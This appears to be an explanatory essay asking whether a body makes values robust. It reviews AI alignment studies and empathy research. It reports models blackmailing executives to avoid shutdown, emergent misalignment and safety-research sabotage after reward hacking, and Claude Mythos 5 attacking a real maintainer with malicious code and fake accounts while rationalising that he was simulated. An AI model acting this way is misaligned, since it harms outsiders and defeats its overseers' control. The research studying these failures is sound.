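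In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mostly from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. When the model acted as an agent in a tense situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

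These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the motivation claim, since text alone changed what the models did. They also fit May's view that a motive can begin with a reason. But it is hard to tell whether the trained model acts for the reasons it gives, or whether the reasons just describe the intended character in more detail than examples of good behaviour alone do. Training on the constitution also didn't fully instil the character, since the model afterwards gave different answers about its values when asked what "Claude" thinks and when asked what "you" think.

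Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Problems also continued after they published. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed four case studies of misbehavior by models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### When training carries over badly

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios like the blackmail tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training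 had relied on the broader methods.

Bad conduct can spread much more easily from one kind of task to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, in about 20 per cent of its answers to a set of selected questions, the model gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

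That comparison suggests the model was learning what sort of character would write such code. Someone who secretly plants a security hole is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes one for a class is only being helpful. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic similarly found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research. Most of this wider misconduct disappeared when the model's instructions during training allowed cheating.

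The idea of a character may also explain why good training sometimes has only narrow effects. An honest agent would refuse to blackmail an executive, but so would an agent that had learned only a rule against blackmail. Giving reasons for the refusal helps rule out the second possibility. None of this requires a body, though it doesn't explain why a model would ignore a harm it can describe.

### An attack on a stranger

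In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several of them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that a model acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

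Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using replays without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

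After about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when given all 16 statements about a real victim, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. The model may have needed both the statements and the instruction to stop, but an agent that cared about the maintainer shouldn't have needed the instruction.

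Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked often in replays where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. The model also answered that the maintainer was simulated more often the longer it worked on the attack.

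They then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how common such attacks are.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
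| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models that came after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence about its values, because it mostly stopped when it thought an attack wouldn't work. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2 per cent of runs. Its successors did so much more often, so they may have become better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate might be lower in a real network.

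Anthropic replayed a separate incident with two of the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". Each time, the model had first stated that its surroundings were simulated.

### A missing body or the wrong incentives?

People who think values need a body can explain the incident by saying that Mythos 5 could state the harm but had no feeling to stop it. Most people who found out that they were attacking a stranger would feel sick or ashamed, and the feeling would interrupt them even if the job was unfinished. Zare (2026) makes a similar argument in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Zare accepts that emotion vectors influence what a model does but denies that the model has a character, partly because it has no body to regulate and so nothing is at stake for it.

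However, all eight models in the table lack a body, and their rates range from zero to 60 per cent. The missing body can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than Opus 5. Differences in training might explain it, along with differences in ability and in how readily each model recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. This would explain why the bad arguments all supported continuing. They admit that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how the companies trained these models.

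Some of the evidence does not favour the incentives explanation. In the replays where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. We would expect a model not to mention the victims if nothing alarms it, but also if its training rewarded it for concentrating on the task.

People with ordinary bodies also fail to act on their values when the incentives are bad enough. An insurance salesman on commission may persuade himself that a pensioner needs the most expensive policy, though he would see what was wrong if a colleague sold it to his own mother. His bodily feelings don't stop him. At most, such feelings are one of several things that restrain people when they would gain by acting badly. A model without them would depend more on its training for restraint, which makes bad incentives more dangerous but doesn't mean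 that only a body could correct them.

Zare also thinks that character requires continuity over time and a model of oneself that connects past experience to lasting values. These conditions fit the incident at least as well as the bodily condition does. Mythos 5 relied on its own summaries to remember the task, and the original summary wrongly described real people as simulated. Better records might have prevented part of the problem, but the 16 corrections show that they wouldn't have been enough.

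Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalising only one of them for harming outsiders. They would then test both in unfamiliar situations that neither could easily recognise as a test. If the penalised copy's conduct came to match its stated judgements, training would have closed the gap between them without a body. If it still attacked outsiders whenever the situation was new enough, the case for some deeper source of concern would be stronger. The results with advice on dilemmas suggest that training can close much of the gap, but those experiments didn't also reward the model for completing its task by any means.

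### Goals that nobody wrote down

Heylighen holds that language models have acquired preferences but no goals of their own. He could accept much of this, because AISI gave Mythos 5 its goal and the blackmail scenarios also supplied goals. In one scenario that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model reasons that its purpose is to serve American interests and that shutting it down would stop it from doing so.

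This reasoning is a problem for Heylighen's example of the power cut, in which an AI system does nothing to restore its electricity. A model that blackmails an executive to prevent a shutdown is trying to keep itself running. It did this in a fictional company, to pursue a goal it had been given, but almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on, so a model needs neither hunger nor a fear of death to resist shutdown. Heylighen may be right about where a model's goals come from, but that is little reassurance about what the model will do to achieve them.

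Some of a model's values may not come from instructions. Nobody told Mythos 5 to value finishing a task above the interests of strangers, yet it acted that way across many different scenarios. That disposition may be lasting enough to count as a value, and a stronger one than any concern it has for those strangers. Heylighen would reply that the model only acquired this preference in training. That is probably right, but people acquire most of their values too, and a salesman who learned his ambition from his employer still has it outside work.

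## Does a body make values more robust?

A nurse can sincerely value her patients' comfort and still fail them. A manager might talk her into leaving someone in pain to save money. She might not know what comfort requires for a patient who can't speak. If the hospital scores nurses on how few patients complain, she might sedate everyone on the ward. Her value is robust if she holds to it under argument and pressure, applies it sensibly in new situations, and doesn't reduce it to the extreme pursuit of one measure.

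Language models have trouble with all of this, and what they learn in training often generalizes poorly. Some people think a body would help because it supplies signals, limits and risks that text does not.

### Signals that keep coming back

People feel pain when they are injured and hunger when they miss a meal, whatever anyone has told them. If their values rest on these signals, those values get regular support that talk can't remove. A model's values came largely from text, so more text might undo them.

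Talk can reduce pain. In a study by Rütgen and colleagues, people who believed that a fake painkiller was real rated their shocks as clearly less painful. It is still much harder to talk someone out of pain than out of most opinions, but pain supports only a narrow value, since a second burn renews a woman's aversion to being burned without reinforcing her honesty.

People can also hold to a value despite strong bodily signals to abandon it. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike for political status after 46 to 73 days without food. Doctors who look after hunger strikers report that hunger usually fades after the first few days, so it is a less persistent signal than the argument assumes. But starvation causes other suffering, which the men could have ended by eating. In 1963, the Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức burned himself to death in Saigon to protest against the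 government's treatment of Buddhists. David Halberstam, a reporter who was there, wrote that the monk did not move as he burned.

Such people are rare, so an experiment that the physiologist Ancel Keys ran in Minnesota in 1944 and 1945 may be a better guide to the rest of us. He kept 36 conscientious objectors on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. They had volunteered because the results would help doctors feed starving civilians after the war. As they lost weight, they became irritable, avoided company and thought constantly about food. Hunger seems to have made them care less about the people around them, yet 32 of them completed the experiment.

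Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, suggest one way suffering could narrow a person's concern for others. They think empathizing with someone's pain means imagining it, and that a pain a person feels overshadows one she imagines. If so, a man with a severe toothache will find it hard to imagine his wife's sore back, even though he knows better than most people what pain is like.

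### Appetites with limits

A body has several needs, and each can be satisfied. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostasis, food stops being rewarding once an animal is full, and thirst makes eating less rewarding even before then. An agent built like this has little reason to pursue food without limit.

The shard theorist Quintin Pope made a similar point about human values in general on the podcast AXRP. People care less about each additional copy of something they like, and he thinks no simple pattern repeated across the universe would satisfy them. However, he attributes this to learning, which produces many separate influences on people's decisions and could do the same in a neural network.

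Addiction shows that a bodily reward system can also produce the extreme pursuit of one thing. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of how this happens. Suppose a meal has a value of 10, and each meal moves a person's expectation halfway towards that value. Her expectation rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and never passes 10, because the prediction error, the gap between what she gets and what she expected, shrinks as she learns. In Redish's model, dopamine signals this error. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the error never falls below a fixed amount, however much she already expects from the drug. If that amount is 2, every dose adds at least 1 to the drug's value, and after a hundred doses she values the drug at least ten times as much as a meal.

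The model is too simple. A later rat experiment contradicted one of its predictions about learning from cocaine, and many addicted people stop. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 12 per cent became addicted again within three years of coming home. But while an addiction lasts, people can neglect food, work and their children. The limits on hunger and thirst don't prevent this, and they don't limit the desire for money or status, which some people pursue long after they have more than they can use.

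### Having something to lose

Harm to a body is serious and often permanent, which gives people reason to be careful and to stay on good terms with those who could hurt them. A person who loses a leg can't be restored from an earlier copy, as a computer program can. Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on this vulnerability in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so everyone has reason to accept common rules.

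This gives the driver a reason to protect her own leg. It protects other people only if hurting them would also harm her, which is most likely when they are about as powerful as she is. Slaveholders were as mortal as the people they enslaved, but law and weapons shielded them from most of the consequences of cruelty. Chickens cannot retaliate against a farmer. Vulnerability can even make people more dangerous, as when a frightened policeman shoots first.

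### One's own case as a guide

Human bodies are alike, so a girl who has burned her hand can guess fairly well what a burn is like for her brother. This should help her extend her values to new cases. According to the review *The Anatomy of Suffering*, her brain's responses to the two burns would also overlap, but only partly. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* explains that in Tania Singer's scans of women and their partners, the overlap was in the emotional parts of the pain network, not in the parts for physical sensation.

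It is less clear that knowing how her brother feels would make her care. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge argues that it would. A person can't experience every situation, so the brain estimates how good or bad a new one will be from similar ones. "I am burned" and "my brother is burned" are similar, so the brain should rate the second as somewhat bad too. On this view, evolution didn't need to add anything special to make people empathetic.

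Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the spread wouldn't last. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but she'll learn otherwise from her first bite. Similarly, suppose the girl's own burns have a value of −10 to her, and her brother's start at −4 because of the resemblance. When he burns himself, she feels no burn. If each of his burns moves her expectation halfway towards what she felt, their value to her goes to −2, then −1, then −0.5.

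One reader objected that a child depends on her family, so their well-being does predict her own. Byrnes answered that people drop habits that no longer serve them. He grew up knowing that it was dangerous and illegal for him to drive, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. If he is right, having a similar body helps the girl understand her brother but doesn't give her a lasting motive to help him, so that motive must come from something else.

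### Byrnes's sympathy reward

Byrnes thinks it comes from the innate circuit he had already proposed for compassion and spite. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, based on whether a person's brain treats someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about her.

| | The other person isn't thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
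|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: his happiness feels good and his suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when he thinks well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: his suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with him |

When a woman's friend is in pain, Sympathy Reward makes that unpleasant for her, and helping him brings relief. Credit assignment then makes her want him to be well for his own sake. Byrnes thinks such a desire lasts only if rewards keep supporting it, so the reward has to work even when her friend is out of sight. He thinks it does, in the same way that she can fear a spider she can't see, so she also feels bad when her friend is in hospital in another city.

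The reward fails if she doesn't think about the other person, or if she looks at his deformities instead of his face and doesn't respond to him as a person. It is weaker if he seems unimportant to her, and it misleads her if he seems fine when he isn't. If she comes to see him as an enemy, the reward reverses, and his suffering starts to feel good.

Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to undermine it, because thinking about someone else's suffering is unpleasant and looking away is often easier than helping. A man who passes a beggar may take out his phone, tell himself that the beggar would only spend the money on drink, and feel better at once, while still believing that suffering is bad. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone keeps looking. He thinks people do so partly because they enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention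 and they love one another.

Too much sympathy can also be a problem. On its own, Sympathy Reward favours whatever makes people feel better, which gives someone a motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motive, since most people would be ashamed to do it. In his account, people avoid such extremes because their rewards conflict, much as thirst interrupts eating. This fits everyday experience well but remains a hypothesis.

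### Whom empathy leaves out

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a bad guide to helping them. Persson and Savulescu quote his description of empathy as "a spotlight focusing on certain people in the here and now". We empathise more with people who are near, attractive or similar to us, and more with one person than with many.

The World Economic Forum's *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy* (2016) describes a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and three colleagues in which empathy changed what people did but made them less fair. Participants listened to an interview with a terminally ill child and could then move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. About three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay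 objective.

The same article points out that fish arouse little sympathy because they are cold and slimy and can't scream, though there is plenty of evidence that they feel pain. So a person's own body can be a poor guide to the pain of animals that express it differently. An essay on Edge reports that people also empathize less with members of another group, even when the groups are arbitrary, such as a red team and a blue team. Sometimes they enjoy an outsider's misfortune, as Byrnes's theory would lead us to expect.

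Bloom would rather rely on compassion and concern, guided by reason. Persson and Savulescu reply that these have the same biases as empathy, since people also feel more compassion for one identifiable child than for thousands of strangers. They suspect this is because empathy produces compassion, and that without empathy we might not care about anyone, including our own future selves. They propose that we direct our empathy deliberately. Someone who expects severe pain next year feels little about it today, but she can reason that it will be as real as a pain this afternoon, and then picture it. She can do the same for a stranger, or for one member of a large group, and remind herself that each of the others matters as much. They expect this to reduce the bias but not remove it.

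Their premise that people born unable to feel pain can't empathize with people in pain looks wrong, because Danziger's patients, who had this condition, scored normally on a questionnaire about sharing others' feelings. This weakens the claim that concern must begin with having felt the same thing, but it doesn't affect their advice about using the imagination.

### Sick, but still shooting

In July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Serb soldier, helped shoot hundreds of Bosniak men and boys near Srebrenica. Later that afternoon he ran to the bushes and vomited. *Perpetrator Disgust* (Munch-Jurisic, 2022) examines many such cases and rejects the hopeful view that they reveal an instinctive morality. Munch-Jurisic finds that killers mostly treat the reaction as a discomfort to overcome, and that it most often leads to more violence. Anwar Congo, who murdered alleged communists in Indonesia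 in the 1960s, strangled his victims with wire because it was less bloody.

The historian Christopher Browning described something similar in *Ordinary Men* (1992). At Józefów in Poland in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. Many of the others were sickened and some dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people. In later massacres, other units did much of the shooting, which spared the battalion's men much of that distress.

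We can't estimate from this evidence how often disgust prevents a killing, because a study of killers leaves out people whose disgust stopped them before they killed anyone. Most accounts also come from trials or from interviews years later, when the men had reason to seem humane. But the cases show that people with normal bodies can feel violently ill at what they are doing and still continue. *Perpetrator disgust* (2023), a post about the book, describes soldiers who refuse or protest as rare exceptions.

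### Caring about people who aren't born yet

Some people campaign for safer storage of nuclear waste to protect people who will live thousands of years from now. The campaigners will never see those people cry, and don't depend on them for any bodily need. Robust values ought to allow concern to extend to new situations like this, and feelings about people who are present don't explain it well.

Pope's interviewer, Daniel Filan, offered a smaller example: he is vegan, but not because he dislikes the taste of meat. Pope tentatively suggested that people learn to prefer consistent beliefs, so they extend a principle that protects one creature to others. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes long-term plans to a more immediate reward. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor has never experienced being one, but she can feel proud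 today of taking a chemistry class.

Both explanations may be right about the campaigner. Reasoning could lead her to care about distant generations, and pride could keep her going through years of dull meetings. Pride may depend on an innate circuit in her brain, but it has little to do with pain or hunger.

### Does this support shard theory's optimism?

Shard theorists find the human case encouraging. If a baby's crude rewards for sugar and smiles can produce love of friends and strangers, other crude rewards might do the same in a machine. Pope told AXRP that the main lesson he took from the theory was that simple processes can produce complicated values. He noted that blind people have much the same morality as sighted people, and that people who have had only half a brain since soon after birth behave much like everyone else. Humans probably never evolved adaptations for either case.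 He also conceded that the theory can't guarantee a good result, because "some humans are evil".

The comparison with blind people is weaker evidence than Pope suggests, because blind people receive different information from the world but have the same rewards as everyone else, including food, pain, comfort and other people's approval. Testing whether the particular rewards matter requires people whose rewards differ. Danziger's patients had never felt pain, and many seem to care about others anyway. People with psychopathy feel pain and hunger but respond weakly to others' distress, and many care much less about others. These groups are small or differ from other people in many ways, but together they suggest that kindness depends less on pain than on rewards that respond to other people.

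Byrnes makes a related objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply to an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, who wrote that parents shape children into kind adults strikingly well with crude rewards and punishments. Byrnes gives evolution most of the credit, and compares praising parents for their children's kindness to praising them for their children's four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code, which nobody knows how to write. He also denies that human ratings of a model's replies can replace these drives, because the ratings reflect what adults prefer. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from whatever innate reaction first makes a baby laugh.

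The optimists' best answer is that a model may not need the drives. It is first trained on text by people who had them, and Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Developers can also reward kindness to a friend directly, which genes could not do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that safety depends mostly on whether a model rejects harmful options, and its reasons for rejecting them needn't resemble ours. An accountant, for example, can refuse to steal without caring about the shareholders. Developers usually don't change a model's network while people use it, so its kindness can't fade between training runs for lack of reward, as a person's might.

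Pessimists can reply that the danger lies in further training. People keep receiving social rewards all their lives, even when they are alone with their thoughts. A model that learns from task scores is rewarded for kindness only if the score includes it, and training will weaken any scruple that lowers the score. Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to want to follow them. He thinks agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in. He says he doesn't know whether the humanlike behaviour of language models will last.

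The pessimists seem to have the stronger argument about what the human case shows. Learning can turn simple rewards into kindness, but in every example we have, evolution had shaped those rewards for a social animal. Optimism about networks trained on text and task scores therefore has to rest mainly on how those networks behave, and that evidence is mixed, as the attack rates of Claude Mythos 5 and its successors show.

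## Would artificial needs or pain make machines care about people?

If kindness depends on rewards that respond to other people, engineers could try to build such rewards into a machine rather than rely on text and task scores to produce them. Antonio Damasio, whose theory of somatic markers links good decisions to bodily signals, would start with the machine's own welfare. He and several colleagues want to give machines something like a vulnerable body, because they doubt that a machine that cannot be harmed can care about anything.

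### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed that a machine should have a goal of its own, as well as goals from its programmers, such as winning at chess. Its own goal would be to keep itself going, as living things do. It would monitor its internal state and act to keep that state within a safe range. They drew on soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. A robot with a skin that can tear, for example, would have a reason to avoid sharp edges whatever its task. Man and Damasio hoped to find conditions under which machines might "care about what they do or think", but they reported no results.

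A machine that looks after itself may still be indifferent to everyone else. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, therefore propose AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. They argue that machines which only recognise or perform emotion will tend towards sociopathic behaviour. Empathy seems to matter more than vulnerability, since people with psychopathy are as vulnerable as anyone and their vulnerability doesn't make them kind.

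Damasio says empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains how this might work. Programmers would pick internal variables to represent the machine's "integrity" or "health". Bad actions would upset these variables and good ones would steady them. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea. But someone still has to decide which actions are bad. Cheating a customer would lower the machine's "health" only because a programmer connected the two, and the programmer could have penalised cheating directly.

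Kadambi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet given such a model internal embodiment in the biological sense, and proposed tests for models that have it. In one, a model would have to keep a simulated energy level or temperature steady, by resting or finding food, even when this interfered with its task. In another, several agents would share an environment where one agent's internal state affects another's, and researchers would check whether the agents help one in distress. The second test is flawed because, if the environment makes one agent's distress harmful to another, an agent that helps may only be looking after itself.

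The variables don't have to imitate biology. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, an account of the version published in *Neuron*, mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence as candidates.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives the most detailed design. The machine would correct its internal state, anticipate threats to it, and explore its surroundings partly to learn how they affect it. The simplest version changes the reward:

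reward = task reward − λ × (cost of leaving the safe range)

The number λ sets how much internal stability counts. Candia-Rivera hopes that success at a task could never make up for a serious internal failure. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because with λ at 1, a task reward of 10 still outweighs an internal penalty of 5. The full design therefore includes a layer that puts stability first. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that such machines would feel anything. The formula contains nothing about other people, so a machine could satisfy it perfectly without caring what happens to them.

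### Eat or pass

Kingson Man, who helped develop these ideas, has also helped test a small part of them in simulation. The primatologist Frans de Waal had found that when a mesh separates two capuchin monkeys and only one can reach food, that monkey will share it. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a minimal version of this experiment with two artificial agents.

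One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to its partner, which can't act. A fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it is fed. If either stays hungry for ten steps, the run ends.

The possessor's drive is about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) when it is fed and about 3.00 (−ln 0.05) when it is hungry. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, its reward is how much its drive falls. Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor, 20 times each.

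| Can it see the partner's state? | Does the partner's need add to its own drive? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hardly ever shares |
| Yes | No | Hardly ever shares |
| No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Yes | Yes | Shares more when the partner is hungry |

In the last two versions, the possessor's drive includes half of the partner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

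Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. The combined drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or 1.55. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive to 0.05, which cuts the combined drive by about 1.47. Passing also gives the possessor a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which would raise its drive by 2.94, so the expected increase is about 0.29. Overall, passing lowers the expected combined drive by about 1.18.

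Without the added term, the gain of 1.47 disappears and the loss of 0.29 remains, so the possessor should eat. Seeing that the partner is hungry makes no difference, and even the partner's death doesn't lower the possessor's reward, because that reward depends only on changes in its own drive.

Yoshida and Man also decided how selfish the agent would be when they set the weight to 0.5. If it looks only one step ahead, a fed possessor gains from feeding a hungry partner whenever the weight is above 0.1, which is the risk it takes of becoming hungry. If both are hungry, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 should eat first, because its own meal lowers the combined drive by 2.94 and the partner's by only 1.47. With a weight above 1, it should feed the partner first.

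### Where the concern came from

An agent in this simulation can get hungry, and in one version it lets its partner starve even though it knows exactly when the partner is hungry. Needs alone produced self-interest, and concern for the partner came from a term that the designers wrote into the reward. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, similarly concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's regulation of its own body.

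Damasio could accept this, because he asks for empathy as well as vulnerability. In people, evolution may have supplied the extra term, perhaps through circuits like those Byrnes proposes. But the result counts against the hope that a machine will be kind once it knows what need is like.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two more complex worlds, where only agents with the added term learned to help. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner stuck at the other end. In the second, both agents could move around a field, but an occasional accident left one of them unable to move until the other fed it.

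A selfish agent in the field had little reason to help, even though it could be the next to need rescuing. A given agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training made a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Selfish agents might learn to help in a world where they needed each other more often, but they would be cooperating for mutual benefit, and the cooperation would probably stop if one agent no longer needed the other. People would be in a weak position if machines cared about them only on those terms.

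In a final experiment, the possessor could no longer read the partner's state directly. Each agent instead showed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on how hungry it was. The possessor learned to infer its own hunger from its own expression, then used what it had learned to infer its partner's. In the row of squares, pairs survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average when the possessor could do this and also had the added term, but for only about 350 when it lacked the added term.

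This shows how having needs could help a machine understand others, as a girl who has been burned can guess what her brother feels when he is burned. But it worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same rule for turning hunger into an expression. A robot's low battery doesn't make it grimace, so its own needs would teach it little about human faces. It would have to learn from people what a grimace means, as language models already do from text.

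### Concern without a simulated body

If the added term is what makes the agent share food, the agent may not need a body at all. Suppose the possessor has no hunger of its own and its drive is just half the partner's. Passing food to a hungry partner still lowers the possessor's drive by 1.47, and now nothing offsets that reduction. In this small world, the agent's own needs only compete with its concern for its partner.

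Developers already do something similar when they reward a model for helping users, but they have trouble measuring how those users are doing. Yoshida and Man could read the partner's hunger from the program, or from an expression the partner couldn't fake. Developers must rely on signs such as ratings and what users write, which a model can improve by flattering people. Giving the model simulated hunger wouldn't solve this, because its estimates of people's welfare would still depend on the same signs.

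In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried a different way to connect a model's treatment of itself and others. They gave language models matching sentences about themselves and about someone else, and trained them to produce more similar internal activity for both. The models then deceived much less often in a simple test, and in one model the rate fell from about 74 to 17 per cent. In the test, a thief asks which room contains the more valuable object, and the honest answer helps him steal it. So the training made the models more honest, which isn't the same as making them care about the victim. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) adds that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify how a model represents itself and others.

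### Language models that can run out of energy

Several recent experiments give language models a simulated energy supply. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) put five small models in a group where every word a model generated used up energy. The models could earn more by answering exam questions correctly. When a model ran out, it shut down until another model donated some energy.

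Every model had instructions to survive and, depending on the condition, to maximise either its own energy or the group's. In the main experiment, the models with the selfish goal never donated. With the group goal, one model spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and shut down at least once in two of its five runs, though it never shut down under the selfish goal. The need for energy was the same in both conditions, so here too the concern came from the designers, who supplied it in a single sentence of the instructions.

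The donations weren't a very intelligent form of concern. Most went to the two largest models, which used far more energy than they earned, and under the group goal none of the five models earned as much as it spent. When Hansen and colleagues reduced the energy that the larger models used per word, no model shut down and none donated. The models seem to have used donations to revive a member of the group, not to share energy more generally.

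Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave models no goal. They placed two copies of a model next to each other with little energy left and no food. Each copy could share its energy with the other or kill it and take its energy.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
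| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |

These percentages are consistent with only about six trials per model, so the exact figures are unreliable. But under the same shortage, one model attacked in most of its trials and another shared in most of its trials. What a model had already learned evidently mattered more than the need. The prompt's wording also mattered. GPT-4o attacked in only 17 per cent of trials when the prompt described the situation as a game.

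It is also unclear whether making a need more urgent makes agents more cooperative. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food 16 agents had to use each turn to stay alive. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed little food, 29 when they needed more and 8 when they needed the most. Pasichnyk compares this to the way moderate stress can improve human performance. But the game with the highest need lasted 20 turns instead of 60, and much of the drop from 29 trades to 8 came from it ending early. The agents made about 0.4 trades per turn in that game, compared with about 0.5 at the peak and 0.2 when they needed little food. Most conditions had only one run, and trade is weak evidence of concern anyway because both sides expect to gain from it.

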